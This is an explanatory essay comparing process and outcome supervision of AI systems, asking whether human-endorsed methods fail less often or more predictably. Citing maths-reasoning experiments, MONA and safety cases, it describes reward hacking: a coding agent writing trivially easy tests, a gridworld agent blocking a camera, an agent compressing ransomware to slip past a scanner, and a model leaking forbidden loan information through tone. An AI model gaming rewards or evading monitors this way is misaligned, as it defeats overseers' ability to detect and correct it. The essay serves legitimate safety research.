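# Failing less often or failing predictably: what human-endorsed methods offer AI safety

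## Two different claims about methods people understand

Process supervision trains an AI system by rewarding the steps it takes, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Process supervision interests people who work on AI safety because training for steps that a person understands and approves looks safer than training for whatever scores well. Its advocates make two claims, often together. The first is that systems working by approved steps fail less often. The second is that their failures, however many there are, are easier to foresee, limit and catch. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), for instance, lists both higher scores on maths problems and a safety benefit, which is that the model learns to reason in steps people endorse.

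A method can fail more predictably than another and still fail more often. Suppose a hospital pharmacy is choosing between two programs that check prescriptions for dosing errors. Program A misses errors fairly often, but only on prescriptions for small children, and the pharmacists know this. Program B misses fewer errors overall, but its misses follow no pattern that anyone has found. Pharmacists who use program A can send every small child's prescription to a colleague and leave the rest to the software. With program B, they can recheck everything, recheck a random sample, or accept the misses. Program A seems easier to oversee, although it misses more errors. Whether it would also result in fewer patients being harmed depends on how many children the hospital treats and how well the colleague checks their prescriptions.

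*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws a similar distinction using six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's depend on fog. Two more depend on both in a fairly simple way. Predicting the failures of the remaining two would take a much more complicated rule, if they follow one at all. The paper argues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is better. That seems right, but the example holds accuracy fixed, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for predictability.

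### Rewarding the result, rewarding the steps

Ought, a research organisation, set out the contrast in its 2022 post *Supervise process, not outcomes*. The post argues that supervising the process is safer and also suits long-range tasks whose results arrive too late to train on. One of its examples is a model that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Under outcome supervision, the developer reinforces whatever advice came before good returns, without anyone needing to know why it worked.

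The post's example of process supervision is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They first pin down the question, then search for papers. They check whether each paper studied people like them, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. They discard any study that falls short and summarise the rest. If none remain, they loosen the question and search again. A developer could train a model on each of these steps separately, grading how well it searches and how well it screens, without ever finding out how iron affected anyone. Ought expects most systems to fall somewhere between pure process supervision and pure outcome supervision. For example, WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, had recognisable stages, but it learned what to search for from the ratings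 people gave its final answers.

The name "process supervision" also covers two practices that are easy to confuse. In the more common one, people grade written reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had annotators read a model's solutions to primary-school maths problems and mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 step labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, and Lightman's labellers had the correct final answer. This helps graders catch algebra slips, but it also means they knew the correct result before they approved the reasoning.

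Having a model write out its reasoning also doesn't amount to process supervision. Every model that Uesato and colleagues trained wrote out its steps, including the ones they rewarded only for the final answer.

In the other practice, an overseer approves an action or a subtask before anyone knows how it will turn out. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes a version he got from Holden Karnofsky, with the example of an AI working on cheaper laser sensors for cars. The AI thinks while cut off from the outside world and then proposes a step, such as searching the patents or sending a particular email. Occasionally, people freeze the system, judge the proposal without carrying it out, and train on that judgement alone. They don't have to see the AI's thinking. An email proposed after five hours of hidden brainstorming still qualifies, as long as the AI had no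 internet access or human contact during those hours. An overseer could therefore practise this kind of process supervision without reading any of the AI's reasoning, or grade its reasoning without approving actions in advance.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned advance approval into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to pick the action with the highest sum of

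immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term, so that the system picks the action with the highest sum of

immediate reward + approval.

Approval here is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task, and it must not depend on what the action went on to cause. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer could see the point of each step. Grading steps does not by itself impose this restriction, because ordinary reinforcement learning can add up step rewards over a whole task. An early step then earns credit for whatever it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understood why.

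That credit makes reward hacking possible, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step when one undesired action earns the reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that earn the reward together but would not earn it alone. In one of their examples, a coding agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. It can write correct but far too easy tests, then earn the reward with a program that does not solve the problem. The training score records such an episode as a success, so anyone who counts failures by that score will miss it.

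### Approved methods that fail and unapproved ones that work

An endorsed method is a way of doing a task whose steps a human overseer understands and approves before seeing the result. The deployment plan of the James Webb Space Telescope is a good example. Ought points out that engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, and expected this one to work because they understood the plan and the modules. The maths labels fit the definition less well because the labellers already knew the answers, although Lightman and colleagues write of "a human-endorsed chain-of-thought".

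Endorsement records what an overseer thinks of a method, and the overseer can be wrong. Ought itself calls the iron-supplement procedure far from great. Imagine a supplement whose harm shows only after ten years, and suppose that the only studies to run that long were observational. The procedure discards them because they are not randomised, summarises the short trials and pronounces the supplement safe. A careful reader might have approved every step, and the answer is still wrong. (Someone who knew the procedure could, however, have named this weakness in advance.)

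The best-known case in the other direction is "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to find.

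Steps that an overseer would not approve can also succeed without being brilliant. Uesato and colleagues show a model working out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It gets the correct answer, 12, but states along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". This is a trace error, a mistake in the reasoning steps whether or not the final answer is right. An overseer would have had reason to reject both this step and the Go move, although the step was nonsense and the move was good in a way the experts couldn't see. The difference is obvious in a primary-school sum but may not be on harder tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that people can tell an undiscovered good strategy from a bad one that the reward has mis-scored. Most tasks also lack rules like Go's that eventually settle the question.

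Requiring approval therefore limits the quality of decisions, which Paul Christiano says in *Approval directed agents* cannot exceed the lesser of the agent's ability and the overseer's, since a decision goes ahead only if it looks good to both. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he gives the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design based on physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. Requiring endorsement thus prevents some failures and some successes, and the definition of endorsement doesn't determine which effect is larger.

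### The frequency claim and the predictability claim

Let p(x) be the probability that a system fails on task x. A failure is any result the designer would reject if they understood it, including a reward hack. The **frequency claim** is that the average of p(x), over the tasks the system will actually meet, is lower for systems using endorsed methods than for systems selected only for success. The **predictability claim** is that an overseer can more easily anticipate, bound and monitor the failures of systems using endorsed methods, whatever the average is. For program A in the pharmacy, p(x) is sizeable when the patient is a small child and close to zero otherwise, but the average does not show this difference. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) likewise distinguishes predictability from reliability, because a system may fail predictably.

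"Anticipate, bound and monitor" names three separate abilities, and an overseer can have any one of them without the others.

Anticipating failures means predicting where they will occur. A company may know that its translation software garbles idioms in Hungarian contracts but employ nobody who reads Hungarian. It knows where to expect errors, but it won't notice when one happens, and it has no limit on the damage, since an error might change nothing or void the contract.

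Bounding failures means limiting how bad or how common they can be. A shopping assistant with a £50 monthly cap on its payment card cannot lose its owner more than £50 a month. But the owner may not know which purchases will be mistakes, and may never notice them among the sensible-looking receipts.

Monitoring failures means noticing them as they happen. When grid-control software causes a blackout, the operators know at once. But they may have had no idea beforehand where the software would go wrong, and the outage could cover one street or half a country.

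Bounding matters a lot for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of their failures as heavy-tailed, with most benign and some catastrophic. An overseer who predicts nine failures in ten could still miss a catastrophic one.

Four versions of the pharmacy program show that frequency and predictability can vary independently.

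| | Overseer can predict the failures | Overseer cannot predict the failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures are rare** | Misses errors only for two drugs the hospital adopted last month | Misses one error in several thousand, on prescriptions with nothing in common |
| **Failures are frequent** | Misses many errors, all in children's prescriptions | Misses errors every day, across all wards and drugs |

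Developers can easily choose a method that fails rarely and predictably, or reject one that fails often and unpredictably. The choice is harder between frequent failures in a known place and rare ones that could occur anywhere. Developers face this choice whenever an endorsed method scores worse than an opaque one.

How often a program fails and how predictably it fails probably influence each other, though not always in the same direction. A developer who knows where a program fails can often repair it, so predictable failures tend to become rarer. But rare failures leave few cases to learn from, which may make the remaining ones the hardest to predict. Evidence for either claim is therefore weak evidence for the other.

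Some recent work uses the word "predictability" for calibration, which is a different property. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) asks under that heading whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* asks whether the system is correct when it is confident. When a calibrated system reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. The predictability claim is instead about the overseer's forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction, since the predictors it describes can make their forecasts before the system runs and do not depend on the particular model.

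An overseer can use the system's reported confidence in a forecast, but any fault in the report then carries over to the forecast. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not represent its internal reasoning, especially where deception is possible. The same doubt applies to a confidence figure the model writes. The pharmacists who know that program A has trouble with children's doses do not need a warning from the program.

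### Safety cases

The distinction matters in practice when a developer has to justify deploying a system. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The case states its safety objectives, such as the paper's illustrative one that an AI system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stay below one in ten million per year. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system is presumed unsafe. The industry definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also requires the case to be comprehensible, so a sound argument that no reviewer can follow would not meet it.

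Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes. A developer who tested a system with the best available techniques still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Likewise, a developer who used process supervision, training the model to work by steps people approve, needs to explain how that training affects the risk.

If a safety case claims that the system fails less often, the reviewer should ask for failure rates on tasks like those the system will meet in use, measured in a way the system could not have gamed. If it claims that the system fails predictably, the reviewer should ask for forecasts of failure written before the tests, limits that hold even when the forecasts are wrong, and the share of failures that the monitors catch. Monitors cannot tell from a low error rate where to look, and predictable failures may still be too numerous or too severe to accept.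 If a safety case cites process supervision without saying which claim it relies on, the reviewer cannot tell which of these records is missing.

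## The case that endorsed methods fail less often

The main argument that endorsed methods fail less often is that overseers can reject shortcuts. Training that rewards only success will reinforce any method that succeeds on the training tasks, even by coincidence. Suppose every problem on a pupil's practice sheet that contains the word "left" happens to need subtraction. The pupil can get these problems right by spotting "left" and subtracting one number from the other. The next sheet asks how many sweets Amir started with if he ate three and has five left, and the pupil answers two instead of eight. A teacher who marked only the answers on the first sheet could not have foreseen this mistake, but one who asked the pupil to explain each step would have rejected "it says left, so I subtract" because that step doesn't follow. If overseers reject steps like this, the remaining methods should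 mostly work for a reason, and that reason will usually still hold in the next case.

The argument assumes that overseers reject shortcuts more often than they reject good methods they don't understand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. That assumption seems fairly safe in school maths, the setting for most of the experiments. If the argument is right, endorsed methods should do better than others on unfamiliar tasks, though they may do no better on tasks like the training tasks, where the shortcuts still work.

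### The first comparison: similar answers, better reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran their comparison at DeepMind in 2022 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They used about 7,100 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, and every model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For process supervision, they trained this model to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they showed it five worked examples and had it write many solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that ended in the right number, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle.

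In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers then chose one, either by taking the most common answer or using a reward model. They trained one reward model on whether final answers were right and another on the annotators' marks for each step.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
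| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating written solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to nearly the same share of wrong answers. Outcome supervision also took much less labeling, since it needed only a number for each problem instead of a written solution. But the model trained on answers made many more trace errors (last column). These figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model, and annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators marked would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting errors that either marked would raise it to 31.7%.

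A right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a failure here if the designer would reject it once they understood it. The designer of a maths tutor would, since pupils would learn the faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues add a safety reason: they care most about errors that an easy check misses. Anyone with an answer key can discard wrong answers, but the key won't reveal bad reasoning that reaches the right number. The first two models in the table fail on about 31% and 39% of problems if both kinds of failure count, but they are almost level if only wrong answers count. So whether this experiment supports the claim that endorsed methods fail less often depends largely on what the system is for.

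A trace error is also only weak evidence of a shortcut. In the face-mask solution described earlier, the model wrote a nonsense step but multiplied the right numbers in the right order. It would probably have got the answer right with different numbers too. Performance on unfamiliar problems is a more direct test, and the models trained on answers did no worse on it. Uesato and colleagues tried their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection, without further training. All of the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision.

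The answer-trained grader's predictions matched the annotators' step marks 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. When they used such a grader to provide the reward instead of checking the answer directly, trace errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In this setting, then, training a grader on outcome labels achieved much of what process supervision is meant to achieve.

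Uesato and colleagues caution against expecting this elsewhere. In maths, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. Their general rule is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. One of their examples for outcome feedback is chip design, because engineers can measure a layout's power consumption and area, while judging the design step by step would take detailed expertise. In question-answering, another of their examples, the process matters because a user can't easily rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

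### Harder problems and a stronger result

Lightman and colleagues returned to the question at OpenAI in 2023, using GPT-4 as the base model and problems from the MATH dataset. Their step labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained only graders. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the grader picked one. The step-trained grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these estimates to score the solution, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score.

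The step-trained grader chose correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision. The gap grew as the graders had more solutions to choose from. The step-trained grader also did better on 234 questions from science and maths exams released after OpenAI had assembled the base model's training data. It picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained grader and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. This result fits the shortcut argument better than the pre-algebra result did, although Lightman and colleagues say the exam questions differ only modestly from the training problems.

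But the two graders were not trained on the same solutions. The answer-trained one had about ten times as many, and the step-trained one's set consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained grader replaced the human labellers. It labelled the same solutions both step by step and as whole solutions, and an answer check supplied a third set of labels. Small graders trained on the step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on the whole-solution labels came second, noticeably ahead of those trained on the answer check.

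That ordering suggests two separate reasons for the advantage. The answer check accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the large grader often does not. This accounts for the difference between second and third place, and it is the mechanism that the shortcut argument describes. Lightman and colleagues explain first place by the amount of information in a label. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so a grader learns little from a label that only marks the whole solution wrong. A step label also shows where the mistake is. This second benefit would exist even if no model ever took a shortcut, and it has little to do with whether people endorse the method.

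Lightman and colleagues also think the amount of labelling explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In their own data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision began to outperform it as the number of labels grew.

OpenAI concluded from these results that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". An alignment tax is any performance lost by using a safer method, so a negative one meant that the safer method also performed better. The legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a system to produce work people can check, is one form of alignment tax. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the results would generalise beyond maths.

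A contributor to the forum LessWrong, discussing OpenAI's announcement, objected that the experiments measured capability and connected it to safety only by analogy. That seems fair. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards an aligned chain of thought directly, but none of their experiments test whether a system behaves more safely. They also did not train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a grader trained on steps is better at picking good solutions from a large set. A model trained to work by approved steps might also fail less often, but they did not test this.

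### Whether outcomes carry enough information

Since both papers appeared, work on reasoning models has turned largely to rewarding final answers. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. If process supervision does better in practice, they think the likely cause is a weakness in current algorithms.

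Their main result concerns a learner with a fixed set of n recorded attempts at a task, each H steps long. With outcome supervision, the learner receives only each attempt's total reward, but it can estimate the step rewards by finding the rule for assigning them whose totals best fit the recorded ones. It can then use these estimates with any learning method designed for process supervision.

The theorem limits how wrong the estimated rule can be about the average total reward of a new policy, that is, a new way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

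H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of reward rules under consideration and C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy's behaviour. With C fixed, a task with twice as many steps may need eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. That is expensive, but far better than a requirement that doubles with every added step.

Almost everything then depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the recorded attempts did. For example, each room in a row of ten might have two doors that both lead to the next room. The recorded attempts took doors at random, and the new policy always goes left. Half the attempts took the left door in any given room, so C is 2, but only one attempt in 1,024 would have gone left all ten times. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single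 steps is enough to learn from totals. Researchers had generally assumed that this required coverage of whole sequences, which in this example means a factor of 1,024. Single steps are enough because the learner can compare attempts that reach the same room by different routes, and so separate the value of what came before from the value of what came after.

When a language model writes out a solution, its situation at any point is the entire text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing training on preferences between whole responses, that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences. If paths in the building example never rejoined, C would rise from 2 to 1,024 and would double with every further choice. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of system that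 Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues studied, unless the steps are defined so that different solutions can share a situation.

The theorem also doesn't cover misspecified rewards, which are rewards that differ from what the designer wants. It defines the outcome label as the sum of the true step rewards, so a step that deserves to lose marks always lowers the total. The answer check on GSM8K is a different kind of label, because it gives the face-mask solution full marks despite its nonsense step. The same problem arises with the coding agent that writes itself easy tests. With labels like these, more data brings the learner closer to the wrong target. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that outcome labels can expose a wrong step only through its effect on outcomes. If a bad step doesn't change the label, no number of examples will reveal it.

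Jia and colleagues treat outcome labels and step labels equally, assuming that both are true. Their theorem counters the argument that outcomes contain too little information, but it doesn't address the shortcut argument, because a shortcut is a case where the label is misleading.

Even with truthful labels, outcomes are sometimes a poor substitute for feedback on each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that gathers its own data as it learns, and that learns efficiently from outcomes when a similar coverage condition holds. But they also construct a two-step task in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of dimensions in the reward. With feedback on each step, existing algorithms need roughly d² attempts.

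### Experiments since 2025

Recent experiments often leave out the human overseer. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that researchers have cut annotation costs by deriving step labels from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, for instance, has a model continue from a step several times and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. A step can score well this way without being correct or understood by anyone. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. Results from such methods show whether feedback on steps helps, but they are only indirect evidence about methods that people endorse.

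Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, come closest to testing the shortcut argument's prediction. They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams showing which quantity depends on which, so that a program could verify every step. They trained tiny models, with 100 million parameters, first on problems with two to ten operations and then, by reinforcement learning, on problems with 11 to 14. They compared a reward for the right answer with several mixtures of answer and step rewards, and with a strict reward given only when the answer and every step were correct. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in training, including step checks improved first-attempt success by 4–5%.

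This is what the shortcut argument predicts, but the scoring makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as solved only if both the steps and the answer are right. A model rewarded for correct steps has an advantage on that score, and it could gain 4–5% without producing any more right answers. That would still be an improvement for the maths tutor, but not for someone who only needs the answer.

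In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model on GSM8K. They rewarded it either for a correct final answer or for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with step rewards and 53.8% with answer rewards. Mixing in a small amount of the other reward lowered accuracy in both cases, to 61.1% when the reward was nine-tenths steps and to 49.3% when it was nine-tenths answer.

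Palandye and colleagues report in their abstract that step rewards also improved the reasoning, but their measurements suggest the opposite. On a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was logically sound in 22% of solutions from the model trained with step rewards and 40% from the model trained with answer rewards. The step-reward model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, and a smaller share of its steps matched the reference. It tended to write long chains of sums that contradicted one another, while the answer-reward model made more mistakes in setting up and carrying out calculations. Step rewards therefore led to better answers and apparently worse reasoning in this study, whereas Uesato and colleagues found similar answers and better reasoning. With one training run per reward and only 45 problems, neither difference is well established. But the result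 shows how a reward for steps can miss its purpose. A program that rewards each matching calculation doesn't check whether the calculations form an argument, as a person reading the solution might.

Graders have changed as well. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to read a solution, reason in writing, mark every step, and then judge whether the final result was right. They rewarded only that final judgement. With 3,200 labelled solutions and no step labels, the model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step or recognising that there is none. An older grader trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. The new grader started from a newer model that already scored 60.3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the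 kind of label. The training still added about 25 points.

The older grader's score also fell as the problems got harder, from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on the hardest set. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) likewise reports that step graders typically fail to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. Training on human judgements of steps evidently didn't produce a general ability to check them. A model rewarded by such a grader may also learn to exploit it, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes.

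Fan and colleagues also explain why their method works, and the explanation indicates where it should stop working. They show that the information about step correctness in the grader's written thoughts is at least

difficulty − outcome error − looseness.

Difficulty is how uncertain the result is before the grader reasons. Outcome error reflects how often the grader's final verdict is wrong. Looseness is how uncertain the result would remain even if the grader had the correct mark for every step. In maths, looseness is small because sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer. Where the soundness of the steps is a poor guide to the result, a grader can learn to predict results without learning to judge steps. The same training helped less on agent tasks, such as answering questions with search and other tools. Accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the same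 model, and by less for two others.

This formula expresses a point that Uesato and colleagues made in 2022. In maths, a model trained on outcomes learns much of what it would learn from step labels. The claim that endorsed methods fail less often matters most for tasks where that isn't true, and few experiments cover those tasks.

### What a lower error rate leaves out

For maths problems with checkable answers, there is reasonable support for the claim that endorsed methods fail less often. Feedback on steps has usually matched or beaten feedback on answers, though the size of the gain varies and part of it comes from more informative labels. Outside maths, there is reason to expect a larger benefit, because shortcuts are rewarded more when success is poorly measured. The benefit may also be less dependable, because people find it harder to tell a good step from a bad one.

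As in the pharmacy example, the average does not show where the remaining errors fall. The step-trained grader of Lightman and colleagues chose wrong answers on 27% of the fresh exam questions overall, but the rate was 13% on the calculus and physics exams and 47% on the maths competitions. Its advantage over the answer-trained grader was about four percentage points on the competitions, compared with 18 in calculus. Someone planning where to put human reviewers would need these separate figures, and could get them only by testing each kind of question.

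Uesato and colleagues found a difference of this sort between two models with similar error rates. They let each model decline the 30% of questions on which its grader gave the chosen solution the lowest scores. On the remaining questions, the error rate of the model trained on written solutions fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, while that of the model trained on final answers fell about threefold from 16.6%. The declined questions contained nearly nine-tenths of the first model's errors and roughly three-quarters of the second's. The average error rates alone do not reveal this difference. Uesato and colleagues suggest that sounder reasoning gives the grader more information to judge by, but say they would need to investigate further to be sure.

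## The case that their failures are easier to anticipate, bound and monitor

Even if endorsed methods failed as often as others, overseers might find their failures easier to deal with. The simplest reason is that people know what the parts of an endorsed method are for, so they can guess which part will go wrong and check it. Ought means roughly this when it calls process supervision "safety by construction".

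### Parts with known jobs

Ought starts from the problem that nobody can specify a goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. Developers therefore train on proxy measures, which can't fully separate good results from results that only look good. If corrupting an institution or tampering with a sensor is an easier way to a high score than doing the job, a capable enough system will eventually do that instead. Process supervision removes this incentive because training uses no measure of the outcome. Each part of the system has a job that people understand, and somebody has argued in advance that it will do the job well.

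If the iron-supplement procedure gives someone bad advice, they can check the search, the screening and the summary separately. A single network trained to turn questions into highly rated answers has no such stages to inspect.

However, the parts keep their labelled meanings only if developers train each one for its own job. Ought gives the example of MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi using three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Training adjusts all three together to predict good moves, so this network doesn't have to represent the game in a way that anyone could read.

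Knowing each part's job helps overseers anticipate and monitor failures more than bound them. Tracing the bad advice to the screening stage does not limit the harm the advice does. Overseers may also struggle to foresee how the parts will behave together, just as programmers who understand every line of a large program still find surprising bugs. And each part trains on approval, which is itself a score, so a part could learn to produce work that only looks right.

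Ought therefore concludes only that developers "may be able to avoid this failure mode". It also concedes that developers can almost always do better on any one measure by training all the parts together to improve it. Doing so blurs what each part is for, so a developer under pressure to raise a score will be tempted to give up the clear roles that made failures easier to find.

### Which consequences training can reward

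MONA, the DeepMind training method introduced earlier, is a narrower proposal. It changes which consequences of an action count towards that action's reward, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the system's parts.

In a state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γ r(s′, a′) + γ² r(s″, a″) + …,

averaged over what might happen next. Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the sum runs to the end of the task. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less. Setting γ to zero leaves only r(s, a) and makes the agent myopic, or short-sighted, because training then gives it no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA supplies a reason by adding the overseer's approval, A(s, a), to r(s, a).

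Suppose the coding agent that writes its own tests faces a grader that checks only whether the tests are correct, so a thorough set and a far too easy set each get one point. The agent's program then earns 0.6 points on the thorough tests and 1 point on the easy ones. With no discount, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 1.6 points for thorough tests and 2 for easy ones, so it reinforces easy tests. MONA credits the step with one point either way, so training no longer pushes the agent towards easy tests. It will push the agent towards thorough ones only if the overseer's approval takes thoroughness into account.

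Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent choosing an action has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the state after it, and so on. All the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only these two and the state that the action directly produces.

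Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a useless action sound promising, but not to use one step to set up high reward or approval at a later one.

This restriction also affects monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to earn money using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer uses the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to hide the failure by compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by disguising the code, because the ransom arrives at a later step and compression wouldn't make the email look more useful to the overseer.

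Ordinary process supervision carries the same risk as the scanner if earlier steps still get credit for later rewards. Training then favours a process that looks good and achieves a high score by whatever means. Overseers who rely on reading the steps could be worse off than if those steps had never been graded.

### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. First, it wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model graded them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of those tests the program passed. To leave room for training to improve the model, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

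One problem is to write a program that determines whether a triangle is isosceles. A model can write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then pass them with a program that always answers yes. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned tricks like this. Across ten training runs per method, they earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the worse models. Both methods used the same feedback, and both sets of models tried the trick during training, but MONA did not reinforce it.

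The second experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the episode. Each box pushed into the hole earned one point, and each move subtracted 0.01. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first one too. This earns a higher total as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra moves.

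Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent considered rewards. With MONA's single step, the agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. Short-sighted agents often failed at the task when the approval was poor, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a look-ahead length at which the agent did the task without cheating. The approval came from a policy they already knew to be good, so the experiment shows that good approval is enough in this setting, but not that people could provide it for a task they don't know how to do.

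In a third experiment, on loan decisions, models trained with MONA stayed near the best accuracy possible without the information they were forbidden to use.

The hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish the job after each first step and used its result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to pass the forbidden information to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. Math-Shepherd scores steps in a similar way, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such step labels as a source of approval.

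Approval can also come to depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. An overseer who finds a plan hard to judge might set up a prediction market on how well it will do. Traders who noticed the forbidden information in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the step without knowing why it would work. Approval is safest when overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive kind of approval, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.

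### Rarer in one class, easier to catch in the rest

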